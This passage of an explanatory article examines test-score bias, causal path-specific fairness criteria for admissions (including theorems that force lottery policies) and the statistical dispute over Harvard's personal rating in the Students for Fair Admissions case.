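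Friedman, Sacerdote and colleagues (2025), in *Standardized Test Scores and Academic Performance at Ivy-Plus Colleges*, used this approach with 14,620 students who started at several of the most selective American colleges between 2017 and 2023, excluding 2020. Students with a perfect SAT score of 1600 earned first-year grade averages 0.43 points higher, on a four-point scale, than students from similar backgrounds who scored 1200. A comparable difference in high-school grades, between 4.0 and 3.2, predicted a difference of less than 0.1 points.

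If wealthier students inflate their scores with coaching, poorer students with the same scores should be better prepared and earn higher grades in college. Friedman and colleagues checked for this bias and found no sign of it in any group they examined. The table compares each group with other students who also scored 1400, adjusting for high-school grades and other background factors.

| Group | Difference in first-year average | Difference in share with any grade of C+ or lower |
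|---|---|---|
| Less advantaged high schools | −0.03 | +1 percentage point |
| Lowest family incomes | −0.04 | +6 points |
| First generation at college | −0.07 | +5 points |
| Underrepresented racial and ethnic groups | −0.11 | +10 points |

The differences for high schools are too small to distinguish from chance. The others are statistically significant, and all are in the opposite direction from what coaching would produce. This is consistent with older research. In *Unfair Treatment vs. Confirmation Bias?*, Dorans (2010) says it is well established that SAT scores predict higher college grades for Black students than they earn, and reports that high-school grades overpredict by even more. Dorans worked for the Educational Testing Service (ETS), which develops the SAT.

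For a college that wants to forecast first-year grades, this is good evidence that the scores do not underrate disadvantaged students. It is much weaker evidence that the barred path is absent, as the model college shows. We know the test there is biased, yet among applicants who score 56, a linear approximation to the equations gives average preparation of about 0.45 in the disadvantaged group and 0.66 in the other. A researcher who compared scores with later success would conclude that the scores slightly overrate disadvantaged applicants, even though the test takes points away from them.

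This happens because a test score is a noisy measure. A 56 is above average for the disadvantaged group and below average for the other group, so luck has, on average, raised the scores of disadvantaged applicants who get a 56 and lowered the scores of the others who get it. If we remove the bias by giving disadvantaged applicants the scores they would have had with race changed along the barred path, those who score 56 have average preparation of only about 0.09. The noise makes the test overpredict for the disadvantaged group, and the bias offsets part of this overprediction. A finding of equal prediction or slight overprediction is therefore compatible with a considerable effect along the barred path.

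At real colleges, researchers see grades only for students who enrolled, and a student admitted with a low score probably had some other strength. Friedman and colleagues point out that this does not affect their check for bias if those strengths relate to scores in the same way in every group. But a college that gives one group a preference may admit members of that group who have fewer such strengths than other students with the same score, which alone would lower their grades relative to those students.

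The other difficulty is that race may also affect college grades through a barred path. Friedman and colleagues' reasoning depends on colleges judging students "in a system without such bias". But if a student who could afford SAT coaching can also afford a first-year tutor, the same advantage raises both the score and the grades, so comparing them will not reveal it.

High-school grades are another possible measure of preparation, but how well they work depends on the students. Elaine Allensworth, co-author of a 2020 study of Chicago public-school students, found that grades predicted college graduation better than ACT scores did. She notes in The Brown Daily Herald's *SAT, ACT scores more predictive of academic success at Ivy Plus schools* (2024) that this research covered a general population of students before any college had selected them. Friedman and colleagues see a pattern across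 such studies that tests predict better at more selective colleges, perhaps because so many applicants there have grades close to the maximum. By the time of their paper, eight of the twelve Ivy-Plus colleges had announced that they would require scores again.

### Bias in single questions

Test makers also look for bias one question at a time. A question shows differential item functioning if people of equal ability but from different groups have different chances of answering it correctly:

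$$P(Y = 1 \mid \Theta = \theta, A = a) \neq P(Y = 1 \mid \Theta = \theta, A = a')$$

Here $Y = 1$ is a correct answer and $\Theta$ is ability. In practice, ETS compares people with the same total score on the test. *Differential Item Functioning for Minority Examinees on the SAT* (1988), an ETS report, found very few questions with large differences among people whose best language was English, but it found signs that the time limit affected Black and Hispanic students differently. Kulick and Hu (1989), in *Examining the Relationship Between Differential Item Functioning and Item Difficulty*, analysed nine SAT administrations and found that the differences were related to how hard a question was, and that this relationship was strong when they compared Black, Hispanic or Asian American students with white students.

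In 2003, the researcher Roy Freedle argued that the verbal test was culturally biased, because Black students did slightly better on hard questions and slightly worse on easy ones than white students with the same total score. He proposed giving Black students a second score based only on the harder half of the test.

Dorans objected that Freedle calculated the share of correct answers on a question by dividing by the number of people who attempted it, not by everyone who took the test. Suppose two groups are equally able and 40% of each answer a late question correctly. If everyone in the first group attempts it but only half of the other group does, Freedle's method gives 40% for the first group and 80% for the other. Dorans found that correcting the calculation greatly reduced the benefit of the second score. The harder half also had a lower reliability for Black students than the easier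 half, 0.83 against 0.89, because it is poor at telling low scorers apart.

Santelices and Wilson (2010), in *Unfair Treatment?*, re-examined the question with data on Californian students who took the SAT in 1994 or 1999, including about 700 Black students from 1994 and 900 from 1999. They confirmed the pattern for Black students on the verbal test, but Inside Higher Ed reported that they found no such pattern for Latino students. They concluded that the SAT "favors one ethnic group over another".

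Santelices and Wilson's strongest correlation between a question's easiness and its difference between the groups was −0.41, where a negative number means that Black students did relatively worse on easy questions. The same questions in a different section order gave −0.14. Dorans repeated the analysis for the 1999 test with everyone in the country who took it, 28,753 Black and 227,931 white students, and reported −0.18. That figure uses only Black students' answers to measure easiness, whereas Santelices and Wilson used everyone's. On their measure, Dorans's table gives −0.29, so the pattern is weaker in the full data but still present.

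The differences on single questions were small. On the 78 verbal questions, Black students' share of correct answers was at most nine percentage points below, and at most six above, the share expected from white students with the same total scores. Dorans notes that ten questions, each with a ten-point difference, would change the total by one correct answer. ETS also screens questions in advance. Of the 468 verbal questions it used in 1999, one fell into the worst of its three categories, and Black students did better on that question than white students with the same total score.

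Few SAT questions seem to be much more biased than the rest. But because the method compares people with the same total score, the differences must average out to about zero across the test. If coaching added the same amount to a student's chances on every question, it would raise the total score too, and the comparison would not detect it. Freedle's pattern doesn't show whether the total is biased either. Even if Black students do slightly worse on easy questions and slightly better on hard ones than white students with the same total, that total may still be too low, too high or right.

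### Separating the paths within a question

*Equality, Equity, and Causality in Fairness Research* (Suk, 2026) describes a framework that Suk and the statistician Weicong Lyu developed to make item bias an explicitly causal question. The graph has the same shape as the Berkeley one. A person's group affects the answer both directly and through ability, and only the direct path is unfair. Ability is what Kilbertus and colleagues call a resolving variable.

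In a follow-up, Suk and Lyu (2026), in *Identifying Causes of Test Unfairness*, replace the group with parts of it that someone could actually change. One of their examples is a 2019 New York algebra question that students could answer only if they knew how many wheels bicycles and tricycles have. A student still learning English might fail it for want of vocabulary. The same student might also know less algebra, having sat through lessons in a language they only partly understood. Suk and Lyu therefore divide being an English learner into vocabulary, $v$, which affects the answer directly, and comprehension of lessons, $c$, which affects it through ability. The question is unfair if, at some level of ability $\theta$,

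$$\mathbb{E}[Y(v', c) - Y(v, c) \mid \Theta(c) = \theta] \neq 0$$

Here $Y(v, c)$ is 1 if a student would answer correctly with vocabulary $v$ and comprehension $c$, and 0 if not, and $\Theta(c)$ is the ability corresponding to comprehension $c$. Vocabulary changes from $v$ to $v'$ while comprehension stays fixed. A teacher could change vocabulary with a short lesson on the prefixes "bi" and "tri", and comprehension by teaching algebra in the student's first language.

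The same division would help the model college. If it split opportunity into test coaching, which affects only the score, and schooling, which affects only preparation, no variable would carry the influence of race along both a barred path and a permitted one. But the college would have to assume that schooling raises scores only by improving preparation. Suk and Lyu need a similar assumption, that vocabulary has no effect on algebra ability except through its link with comprehension, which is doubtful if students need the vocabulary to follow algebra lessons. They also need records of family income and immigration status, which they think may affect students' answers too.

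Above all, their method needs a measure of each student's ability, either already known or estimated from other questions that are free of bias. Without it, they must assume that the groups are equally able. They do this for a 1980s SAT question about basketball, which about 27% more boys than girls answered correctly. They assume that boys and girls are equally able at algebra and attribute the bias to boys' greater exposure to sport. That kind of assumption is not reasonable for race and the SAT as a whole, because unequal schooling gives every reason to expect differences in preparation. Researchers also cannot take the bias-free questions from the same test if they suspect that coaching or culture affects all of it.

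An experiment can sometimes avoid the problem. A researcher could give the vocabulary lesson to a random half of the English learners and compare their answers with the other half's. The two halves would have about equal ability, and a few minutes on prefixes teaches no algebra, so any improvement would have to come through the barred path. An SAT course is harder to judge because it may teach some algebra along with the tricks. To find out how much, someone would have to measure the students' algebra without using the SAT.

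## When the model college's rule turns admissions into a lottery

Suppose the model college bars the path through test bias and looks for the best admissions policy that path-specific fairness still allows. It wants both graduates and diversity. Nilforoshan and colleagues combine the two aims by giving each applicant with record $x$, meaning race and test score, the utility

$$u(x) = \Pr(\text{graduates if admitted} \mid x) + \lambda\,\mathbb{1}[A = a_1]$$

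The weight $\lambda$ is the extra value of admitting a member of the disadvantaged group $a_1$, on top of that person's chance of graduating. At $\lambda = 1/4$, the value used in the simulation, a disadvantaged applicant ranks level with an applicant outside the group whose chance of graduating is 25 percentage points higher. The simulation has 100,000 applicants, about a third of them disadvantaged, and a college with places for half. A policy assigns an admission chance to each combination of race and score. The total utility, the number of places filled and the fairness condition are all linear in these chances, so linear programming can find the fair policy with the highest utility.

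The best policy was a lottery that admitted every applicant with probability one half, regardless of race or score. Counterfactual fairness led to the same lottery.

### What the lottery costs

By the model's equations, the average chance of graduating if admitted is 50% in the disadvantaged group and about 67.5% in the other, so the lottery produces about 31,000 graduates from 50,000 places. If the college instead admitted the higher-scoring half of each group, it would have as many disadvantaged students as under the lottery and, by a rough calculation, about 38,500 graduates. By also lowering the disadvantaged group's cutoff slightly and raising the other group's, it could have both more graduates and more disadvantaged students than the lottery gives it.

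A policy is Pareto dominated if the college could adopt another, without exceeding its number of places, that at least one decision-maker likes more and none likes less. It is strongly Pareto dominated if every decision-maker prefers the alternative. The decision-makers all share the utility above, but each may choose any $\lambda$ from zero upwards. They agree about who is the stronger candidate within each racial group and disagree only about how to compare candidates across groups.

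With such decision-makers, an undominated policy must have a single cutoff for each group. If a policy rejects one disadvantaged applicant and admits another with worse prospects, swapping them produces more graduates and leaves diversity unchanged, so every decision-maker prefers the swap.

Theorem 1 of Nilforoshan and colleagues extends the finding beyond the simulation. It assumes that $W$, the facts on which the criterion compares people, sorts applicants into finitely many categories, at least two of which can contain members of every racial group. It also assumes that each group can include applicants worth admitting and that utilities vary continuously, so that no block of applicants ties exactly. Under these assumptions, for almost every population, every policy that satisfies path-specific fairness is strongly Pareto dominated. "Almost every" is a technical term here, similar to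 saying that a dart almost never hits the exact centre of a board.

The proof compares the number of equations with the number of cutoffs. A college with two groups has two cutoffs to choose, but the number of places means that choosing one determines the other. The fairness condition adds several more equations, which the two cutoffs could all satisfy only by a coincidence that a tiny change in the population would destroy. The assumption about ties matters because a college can admit different shares of the people tied at a cutoff, so it has more than the cutoffs to adjust. For a related criterion, the appendix includes constructed populations in which ties allow a fair policy that is not dominated. Ties occur in practice because real test scores come in steps.

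The theorem proves that a better policy exists, but not how much better it is. The loss could be trivial in one population and large in another, as it is in the simulation.

### Why all the chances must be equal

Theorem 2 explains the lottery and applies when $W$ is the applicant's whole record, here race and score. The points lost along the barred path depend on preparation, which the committee cannot see, so a disadvantaged applicant who scores 52 could have a changed score of 55, 56.5 or, with very small probability, almost anything else. The argument has four steps.

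1. Find the record with the highest admission chance. Suppose it belongs to disadvantaged applicants who score 70, and the chance is 0.9.
2. By the fairness condition, these applicants must have the same chance after the change of race. That chance is an average of the admission chances in the other group, weighted by how likely each changed score is.
3. None of the chances in this average exceeds 0.9, yet the average is 0.9. If every score is possible after the change, every member of the other group must have a chance of exactly 0.9.
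4. For any other disadvantaged applicant, the same condition again gives an average over the other group's chances. These are all 0.9, so this applicant's chance is 0.9 too.

Everyone therefore has the same chance of admission, which the number of places limits to one half. The third step holds however unlikely a changed score is, as long as its probability is not zero.

The general theorem allows a fair policy to depend on any part of the record, $Z$, that the barred paths do not affect. If, among people with the same $Z$, the change of race could lead to any record in the other group, then a fair policy can use only $Z$. The model college records nothing that qualifies as $Z$. If it also recorded age, and age had no causal connection to race, it could admit people by age but still could not use their scores. Nilforoshan and colleagues regard this as an unintended result of the formalism.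 The lottery arises partly because the committee knows so little about applicants. The criterion would work better for a college that could observe preparation directly. That college could admit on preparation alone, because the barred path does not alter it.

### Whether the change of race reaches the committee

The second step replaces the applicant's score and also moves the applicant into the other racial group. But the college permits the direct path from race to the decision, so under the definition the committee should still see the applicant's actual race. Nilforoshan and colleagues keep the actual race when they work through the definition in their main text, but they use the changed race in their proof and in their linear programme for finding the best policy.

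An example with two scores, low ($L$) and high ($H$), shows the difference. The invented probabilities below describe each applicant's score after a change of race along the barred path.

| Applicant | Changed score is low | Changed score is high |
|---|---|---|
| Disadvantaged, low score | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Disadvantaged, high score | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Other group, low score | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Other group, high score | 0.3 | 0.7 |

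Write $d(a,t)$ for the admission chance of someone of race $a$ with score $t$. If the committee sees the actual race, the criterion requires

$$d(a,t) = \sum_{t'} d(a,t')\,P(\text{changed score } t' \mid a,t)$$

For a disadvantaged applicant with a low score, this is $d(a_1,L) = 0.7\,d(a_1,L) + 0.3\,d(a_1,H)$. Subtracting $0.7\,d(a_1,L)$ from both sides gives $d(a_1,L) = d(a_1,H)$, so low and high scorers in that group must have the same chance of admission. The same holds in the other group, but no equation connects the two groups. The college could admit 80% of disadvantaged applicants and 35% of the others, choosing by lottery within each group.

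If the committee sees the changed race, the first equation becomes $d(a_1,L) = 0.7\,d(a_0,L) + 0.3\,d(a_0,H)$, where $a_0$ is the other group. The 80% and 35% policy now fails because the left side is 0.80 and the right side is 0.35. The four-step argument applies, so all four chances must be equal.

If the college also bars the direct path, the definition therefore leads to a single lottery for everyone. Counterfactual fairness bars that path, so the result for it still holds. If the college bars only the path through test bias, as in the simulation, the definition leads to a separate lottery for each group.

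A separate lottery for each group would have changed the simulation's result. The average disadvantaged applicant has a utility of $0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75$, compared with 0.675 for the others, so the best policy would admit every disadvantaged applicant and a quarter of the others by lot. With $\lambda$ below about 0.175, it would instead admit no disadvantaged applicants and three-quarters of the others. The criterion permits both policies because it places no limit on the direct path. Both are also strongly Pareto dominated, since the college could keep the number admitted from each group unchanged and choose the highest scorers where it now selects by lot.

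*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues, 2023), a journal article that incorporates most of the 2022 paper, still contains the mismatch. Its worked example keeps applicants' actual race, while its proof averages over people of the other race. Corbett-Davies and colleagues did correct one condition of the theorem. The 2022 version required that the change could lead to records of either race, which is impossible if the change fixes the race. The new version requires only that it could lead to records in the new group, which fits the proof but not the worked example. They still write that path-specific fairness in this example "requires admitting all applicants with the same probability".

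They also ran a new simulation, with a million applicants and places for a quarter of them, and plotted every policy that each criterion allows. For both counterfactual and path-specific fairness, the policies form a single line, from admitting nobody to filling every place by lottery. If the committee saw applicants' actual race, the path-specific policies would cover an area, because the college could set each group's chance separately.

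### Ways out of the lottery

The averaging argument fails if the committee can work out each applicant's changed score exactly. Nilforoshan and colleagues give the example of changing race moving every score by the same number of points. If the shift were 4.5 points, the college could set cutoffs of 54 for disadvantaged applicants and 58.5 for the others, and anyone who passed their own group's cutoff would pass the other group's after the change.

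This escape, too, depends on the committee seeing the changed race. If the committee sees the actual race, a disadvantaged applicant who scores 52 fails the cutoff of 54 but would pass it with the changed score of 56.5. To make the two cutoffs fair, the college must bar the direct path. It then has to use race to cancel the test's bias, much as the insurer's race term cancelled the effect of car colour.

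An appendix by Kusner and colleagues helps explain why a constant shift is special. When the shift is constant, a college can recover each applicant's background term by subtraction, as in the insurer's case. Decisions based on that term alone are counterfactually fair and give every group the same admission rate. The model college cannot do this because its shift varies with preparation. Nilforoshan and colleagues expect constant shifts to be rare in practice, since race probably affects scores in complicated ways.

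The college can also avoid the lottery by comparing applicants on only part of their record. If $W$ records only whether an applicant scored above 55, the criterion requires equal averages within the group of high scorers and within the group of low scorers. Theorem 2 no longer applies, but Theorem 1 does, so the fair policies are still usually dominated.

Theorem 1 does not cover counterfactual fairness, although the 2022 paper includes it in its summary of the result. The theorem requires categories of $W$ that mix the races, which is impossible when $W$ includes race, as it does in counterfactual fairness. Corbett-Davies and colleagues acknowledge this gap and point to the lottery theorem, which gives a stronger result under slightly different conditions. Theorem 1 also leaves out criteria that compare only each race's overall admission rate, or only the average for the whole population.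 Judging by the counting argument, these usually fail as well, since they impose one equation for each of the two groups in addition to the limit on places.

If the direct path is permitted, comparing overall rates helps even less. The barred path lowers nearly every disadvantaged applicant's score, so at any realistic cutoff, the group's pass rate is lower than it would be without that path.

### Choosing policies by their consequences

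Nilforoshan and colleagues would drop the fairness condition and choose the policy with the best expected results. The college would include its preference for diversity in the utility and admit the half of applicants with the highest $u(x)$. It would still need causal reasoning to predict what happens to people if it admits them. The researchers acknowledge that it is hard to make such predictions and to find out how much people value each outcome. American colleges also face a legal obstacle, since such a policy would generally use race openly.

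For decisions outside admissions, Corbett-Davies and colleagues suggest listing the competing aims, plotting (where possible) the policies that can't be improved on one aim without doing worse on another, and settling the remaining disagreement through something like the legislative process. Some of them have surveyed Americans on how to balance competing goals when an algorithm allocates government benefits.

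Their main example is a hospital programme for patients with complex needs, which Obermeyer and colleagues had studied earlier. The example uses data on about 43,000 White and 5,600 Black patients and assumes about 1,000 places. When the programme enrolled the patients most likely to have high costs, it took in 758 high-cost patients and 205 Black patients. Requiring it to miss the same share of high-cost patients in each racial group reduced those numbers to 747 and 113. This requirement concerns error rates, not causal paths, so the example supports their general approach more than their case against path-specific fairness. Among women aged 25 to 34, the same requirement increased the number of Black patients enrolled.

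Enrolling patients by predicted cost was also a poor policy. Black patients had more chronic illness than White patients with similar predicted costs, probably because they had worse access to care. Race affected the measured outcome, cost, through a path unrelated to medical need. A hospital that judges policies by their results must still decide which influences on its measure of success to accept. Corbett-Davies and colleagues treat this as a problem of choosing what to predict, and suggest enrolling the patients whose health the programme would improve most.

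That advice counts against the utility in the admissions model, which gives the college full credit for graduates who would have earned a degree elsewhere. The applicant who scored 52 has a 62% chance of graduating if admitted and 50% if rejected, so admission adds 12 percentage points. For someone with preparation of 1.5, the chances are 82% and 73%, so admission adds only 9. A college that wanted to add the most graduates would admit the less prepared of these two applicants.

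### Replies from defenders of causal criteria

*Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Offs* (2024) observes that an unconstrained search can always do at least as well as a constrained one by its own measure, so some loss from a fairness constraint is unsurprising. The 2022 result is surprising because the constraint reduces both graduation and diversity. But the unanimous preference for another policy is among decision-makers who care only about those two aims. It doesn't cover applicants, and a move from the lottery to cutoffs would reduce a low scorer's chance of admission from one half to zero. The comparison also excludes anyone who objects to the barred influence for its own sake, since the utility gives that objection no weight.

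Some researchers give fairness priority over the best overall results. *Fairness-Aware and Interpretable Policy Learning* (2025) imposes a fairness constraint and then looks for the highest-value policy that satisfies it. This may reduce one group's benefit to make the decisions fairer. If people have a right not to lose a place because of a biased test, a better average result for their group does not answer their complaint. Corbett-Davies and colleagues accept that someone might favour a fair process on principle, or because it builds trust, but they think the mathematical criteria often lack a clearly stated ethical basis. The lottery removes the biased test's influence, but it also ignores everything the test legitimately measures. Because it assesses no one, it is hard to see how it could satisfy a right to an unbiased assessment.

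Other defenders weaken the criterion to allow a small effect. Nabi and Shpitser, for example, hold the barred effect near zero. Corbett-Davies and colleagues reply that their critique also applies in spirit to approximate constraints. They seem to be right about the lottery. In the two-score example, with the committee seeing actual race, a tolerance of three percentage points limits high scorers to a ten-point advantage within their group. Theorem 1 is more vulnerable to this defense, because its proof relies on tiny changes in the population breaking exact equalities, and a tiny change would not break an approximate one.

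Permitted paths can have limits too. *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity* (2023) requires the trait's effect on a prediction to be zero along barred paths and to match its effect on the real outcome along permitted ones. *Mind the Gap* (2024) keeps barred paths and paths permitted without limit, and adds an intermediate category in which the trait must affect the prediction exactly as much as it affects the real outcome. For the model college, this category could rule out rejecting every disadvantaged applicant, which the original criterion allows, but it would not loosen the condition on the barred path that causes the lotteries.

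*Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity* also measures effects across a population and does not require equality for each record. Under its assumed causal graph, ordinary data determine these effects, and Theorem 2 does not apply to them. However, this approach protects individuals less, and some defenders consider protecting individuals the purpose of a causal criterion. In *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, Silva (2024), who proposed counterfactual fairness with three others, argues that it concerns individuals and that equal group rates cannot replace it. Silva shows that for any predictor that only equalises group rates, there is a causal model that fits the data but under which the predictor is not counterfactually fair.

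*Double Fairness Policy Learning* (2026) looks for a compromise between fair decisions and fair results. It proves that at most one policy can be completely fair in both respects, and gives the exact condition under which one exists. When none does, it searches for policies that come as close as possible on both counts. Someone must still choose among those policies and decide how much unfairness in the decisions a better result can justify.

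## The Harvard trial: the dispute over the personal rating

In 2014, Students for Fair Admissions sued Harvard, claiming that the college discriminated against Asian American applicants. At the trial in 2018, the statistical argument was mostly about whether a model of admissions should include the personal rating, one of Harvard's own scores. The two sides were arguing about a path that runs from race through the rating to the decision, though neither used the terms of path-specific fairness.

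US law at the time allowed colleges to treat race as one advantage among many, and Harvard openly did so for Black and Hispanic applicants. That policy favoured neither Asian American nor white applicants, so the experts mainly compared those two groups.

### How Harvard rated applicants

An admissions officer read each application and gave academic, extracurricular, athletic and personal ratings, with 1 as the best score. The officer also rated the letters from teachers and the school counsellor, and gave an overall rating. Harvard let officers consider race in the overall rating but denied that they used it in the personal rating. A committee of about forty officers then decided on applicants by majority vote, without a formula.

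The personal rating covered qualities such as kindness, courage and leadership. Harvard's vague instructions defined a 2 as "very strong", a 3 as "generally positive" and a 4 as "bland or somewhat negative or immature". Alumni interviewed most applicants and gave them a separate personal rating.

The table comes from *Asian American Discrimination in Harvard Admissions* (Arcidiacono, Kinsler and Ransom, 2022). It leaves out recruited athletes, the children of alumni and staff, and applicants on a special list that included donors' relatives, all of whom had large advantages.

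| Share rated 2 or better | White | Asian American |
|---|---|---|
| Academic | 45.3% | 60.2% |
| Extracurricular | 24.4% | 28.2% |
| Athletic | 12.8% | 4.8% |
| Personal, by admissions officers | 21.3% | 17.6% |
| Personal, by alumni interviewers | 49.9% | 50.3% |

Harvard admitted 4.9% of these white applicants and 5.1% of the Asian Americans. The complaint was that the Asian Americans had stronger applications and should have had a higher admission rate. Among applicants in the top tenth for grades and test scores, admissions officers gave a high personal rating to 22% of Asian Americans, 30% of white applicants, 34% of Hispanic applicants and 47% of African Americans.

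### The two experts' models

Peter Arcidiacono, an economist at Duke, testified for the plaintiffs, and David Card, an economist at Berkeley, testified for Harvard. Both had records of more than 150,000 applicants to the classes graduating from 2014 to 2019 and used logistic regression, which estimates how the odds of admission change with one factor when the other recorded factors stay the same.

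Arcidiacono left the personal rating out of his model because he thought race had influenced it. If admissions officers give Asian Americans lower ratings because of their race, a model that compares only applicants with equal ratings leaves that part of the penalty out of its estimate. Card included the rating, and in a report filed in *Students for Fair Admissions, Inc. v. President and Fellows of Harvard College* described it as an important factor in admissions decisions. At trial, Harvard argued that the rating recorded qualities missing from the rest of the data.

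Arcidiacono also excluded the specially advantaged applicants and pooled all six years, while Card included them and modelled each year separately. The table gives the estimated effect of being Asian American rather than white on the chance of admission. The figures in the first row come from Arcidiacono and colleagues.

| Model | Without the personal rating | With the personal rating |
|---|---|---|
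| Arcidiacono | −1.02 percentage points | −0.54 points |
| Card | Negative, statistically significant | Slightly negative, not significant |

The trial judge, Allison Burroughs, adopted Card's model with one of Arcidiacono's adjustments. In that version, the estimated effect of being Asian American on the chance of admission was well below one percentage point whether or not the model included the personal rating. The effect was statistically significant only when the rating was left out.

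A difference of one percentage point is large at a college that admits one applicant in twenty. Arcidiacono and colleagues estimate that treating Asian Americans as white applicants would have raised their admission rate by about 19%. In the model without the personal rating, the coefficient for Asian American men from families that are not poor is −0.466. Treating such an applicant as white therefore adds 0.466 to his log-odds, which raises a 10% chance of admission to 15%. With the rating included, the coefficient is −0.330 and his chance rises to 13.4%.

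The average effect of a penalty also depends on how many of the applicants included had no real chance of admission. In a rebuttal report in the same case, Arcidiacono objected that Card's models included many such applicants, who would be rejected with or without a penalty. In Arcidiacono's own model, the penalty was 0.02 points for the weaker half of Asian American applicants and 6.2 points for the strongest tenth.

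### Two graphs for the same data

Write $A$ for race, $R$ for the personal rating and $D$ for the decision. Let $Q$ stand for whatever the essays and letters convey about an applicant that the database does not record. Both experts allow for a possible direct path, $A \to D$. They differ over how race comes to be related to the rating:

$$\text{Arcidiacono:}\quad A \to R \to D \qquad\qquad \text{Card:}\quad A \to Q \to R \to D$$

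In Arcidiacono's graph, officers give different ratings to equally good files because of race. In Card's, the files differ and the officers rate them accurately. (Card claimed only that race and these qualities were correlated, so the arrow from $A$ to $Q$ may stand for a shared background cause.)

An invented example shows why admissions data alone can't settle whether the personal rating was biased. Suppose 1,000 white and 1,000 Asian American applicants have identical grades and activities. Officers give a high personal rating to 200 of the white applicants and 160 of the Asian Americans. The committee admits 20% of those with high ratings and 1% of the rest, whatever their race, so it admits 4.8% of the white applicants and about 4.0% of the Asian Americans. A model that includes the rating estimates no effect of race, while a model that omits it estimates a penalty of about 0.8 percentage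 points for Asian Americans. These numbers would be the same whether the officers marked down 40 deserving Asian Americans or 40 fewer Asian Americans had letters praising their leadership.

The real estimates can be divided in a similar way. Let $\delta$ be the direct effect of race on the decision, $\beta$ the effect of officers' bias in the rating, and $\kappa$ the effect of differences in the files. If effects simply add up, which is only roughly true in a logistic model, and if the files matter only through the rating, then

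$$\text{with the rating: } \delta \qquad\qquad \text{without the rating: } \delta + \beta + \kappa$$

On Arcidiacono and colleagues' figures, $\delta$ is −0.54 and $\beta + \kappa$ is −0.48. The penalty is therefore 0.54 points if we permit the whole path through the rating, and 1.02 if we bar all of it. Most people would presumably bar $\beta$ and permit at least some of $\kappa$. The penalty would then lie between those two figures if neither $\beta$ nor $\kappa$ is positive, but we can estimate only the sum of $\beta$ and $\kappa$ from the data. Arcidiacono and colleagues think the true penalty may exceed 1.02, because they expect Asian Americans' files to be better than white applicants' in unrecorded ways too, which would make $\kappa$ positive.

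Including a biased rating can also distort the estimate of $\delta$. If officers mark down Asian Americans, those who still get a 2 have better files, on average, than white applicants with a 2. Committee members could also read the files, and if good files helped applicants beyond their ratings, Asian Americans' stronger files would hide part of any direct penalty against them.

### What the judge decided

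Burroughs ruled for Harvard in 2019, but she accepted that Asian Americans received lower personal ratings than otherwise similar applicants and that nobody had fully explained why. In Arcidiacono's model, the average Asian American applicant had a 17.8% chance of a high rating and would have had a 21.6% chance without any effect of race. Harvard offered no competing model of the rating.

But Burroughs thought this overstated the effect of race itself. The admissions officers had testified convincingly that they did not use race in the rating, and the model did not include the content of applicants' essays. Teachers and counsellors also seemed to write weaker letters for Asian Americans. Among applicants with an academic rating of 2, about 43% of white students had very strong letters, compared with 37% of Asian Americans. Burroughs concluded that most of the gap probably came from such differences,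 though slight unconscious bias by officers was possible.

Burroughs acknowledged that some of those letters may have been biased but held that Harvard was not responsible for what high schools did. In effect, the ruling barred influences of race that began in the admissions office but permitted those already in the application. That is a reasonable way to decide whether Harvard's officers discriminated, but it is less satisfying for a student whose teacher wrote a lukewarm letter because of a stereotype, since Harvard's use of the letter lowered the student's rating and chance of admission.

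In *Students for Fair Admissions v. President & Fellows of Harvard* (2020), a federal appeals court upheld the trial judge's ruling. It agreed that a model should exclude a variable that race influences and include one that is merely correlated with race and adds information. This rule works badly for a rating that may partly fit both descriptions. The court also treated the cause of the gap as a question of fact, so it would overturn the judge's finding only for a clear error.

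Arcidiacono and colleagues object that accepting the rating as a control would let any institution discriminate by inventing a subjective score, marking the unwanted group down on it, and then pointing out that people with equal scores are treated equally. They have an interest in the case, since Arcidiacono was the plaintiffs' expert and Kinsler was a consultant for the plaintiffs. The objection is still a good one, and it shows why a court needs independent evidence about how officers gave the rating.

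### Evidence that could show bias

Some evidence suggests that the personal rating was biased against Asian Americans. They were stronger than white applicants on the recorded characteristics that predict a high personal rating, yet received lower ones. When Arcidiacono and colleagues added more controls to their models of most other ratings, the estimated effects of race shrank. The estimated effects grew for the personal rating, as they did for the overall rating, in which Harvard admitted using race. Admissions officers at the University of North Carolina (UNC) gave Asian American and white applicants similar personal ratings.

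Burroughs answered part of this by pointing out that, in the same kind of model, being Asian American raises the academic and extracurricular ratings. Arcidiacono attributed that effect to unrecorded strengths rather than favouritism, and unrecorded differences might also explain the penalty in the personal rating. A group that is strong on most measures need not be strong on all of them, as the athletic ratings show. The alumni ratings look like better evidence of bias, because the interviewers had met the applicants and rated the two groups almost equally. However, admissions officers were judging different material, since they relied heavily on letters from teachers and counsellors.

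An experiment would be more informative. Arcidiacono and colleagues consider it impractical to send colleges fictitious applicants because applications contain so much detail, but Harvard has thousands of real files it could use. It could remove names and other signs of race from a random half of a sample and ask officers who had never seen the files to rate them all. If the gap were smaller in the disguised half, knowing an applicant's race probably affected the officers' ratings. If the gap were the same in both halves, it probably came from the letters and essays. The disguise would be imperfect, since many essays reveal the writer's race.

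Researchers could also have people who do not know the applicants' race score the letters and essays, then add those scores to the model of the rating. They could have started with the sample of 480 application files that the parties had at trial. Harvard explicitly told officers reading applications for the class of 2023 to ignore race in the personal rating, so researchers could also compare the gap in that year's ratings with the gap in earlier years. A sudden narrowing would suggest earlier bias, although the lawsuit had by then also alerted every officer to the issue.

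### The Supreme Court closes the direct path

In June 2023, the Supreme Court ruled against Harvard and, in a companion case, UNC. The justices ruled on the open preference for Black and Hispanic applicants and did not settle which expert was right about the personal rating. Burroughs had found that the open preference was decisive for about 45% of the Black and Hispanic students Harvard admitted, and that ending it without other changes would reduce the Black share of students from about 14% to 6%.

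In *Students for Fair Admissions* (2023), Chief Justice John Roberts wrote for the Supreme Court's majority, "Eliminating racial discrimination means eliminating all of it." He found the universities' educational goals too vague for a court to measure. He also reasoned that because places are limited, an advantage for some applicants is a disadvantage for others. *The Goose and the Gander*, a comment in the Texas Law Review, notes that the Court did not explicitly overrule the cases that had allowed racial preferences, but that the decision seems to have the same effect.

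A college therefore can't treat the direct path from race to admission as permitted, even for the model college's reasons. Justice Sonia Sotomayor (2023), dissenting with two colleagues, argued that the Constitution's guarantee of racial equality can require attention to race in a society that has never been colourblind.

### What an applicant may say about race

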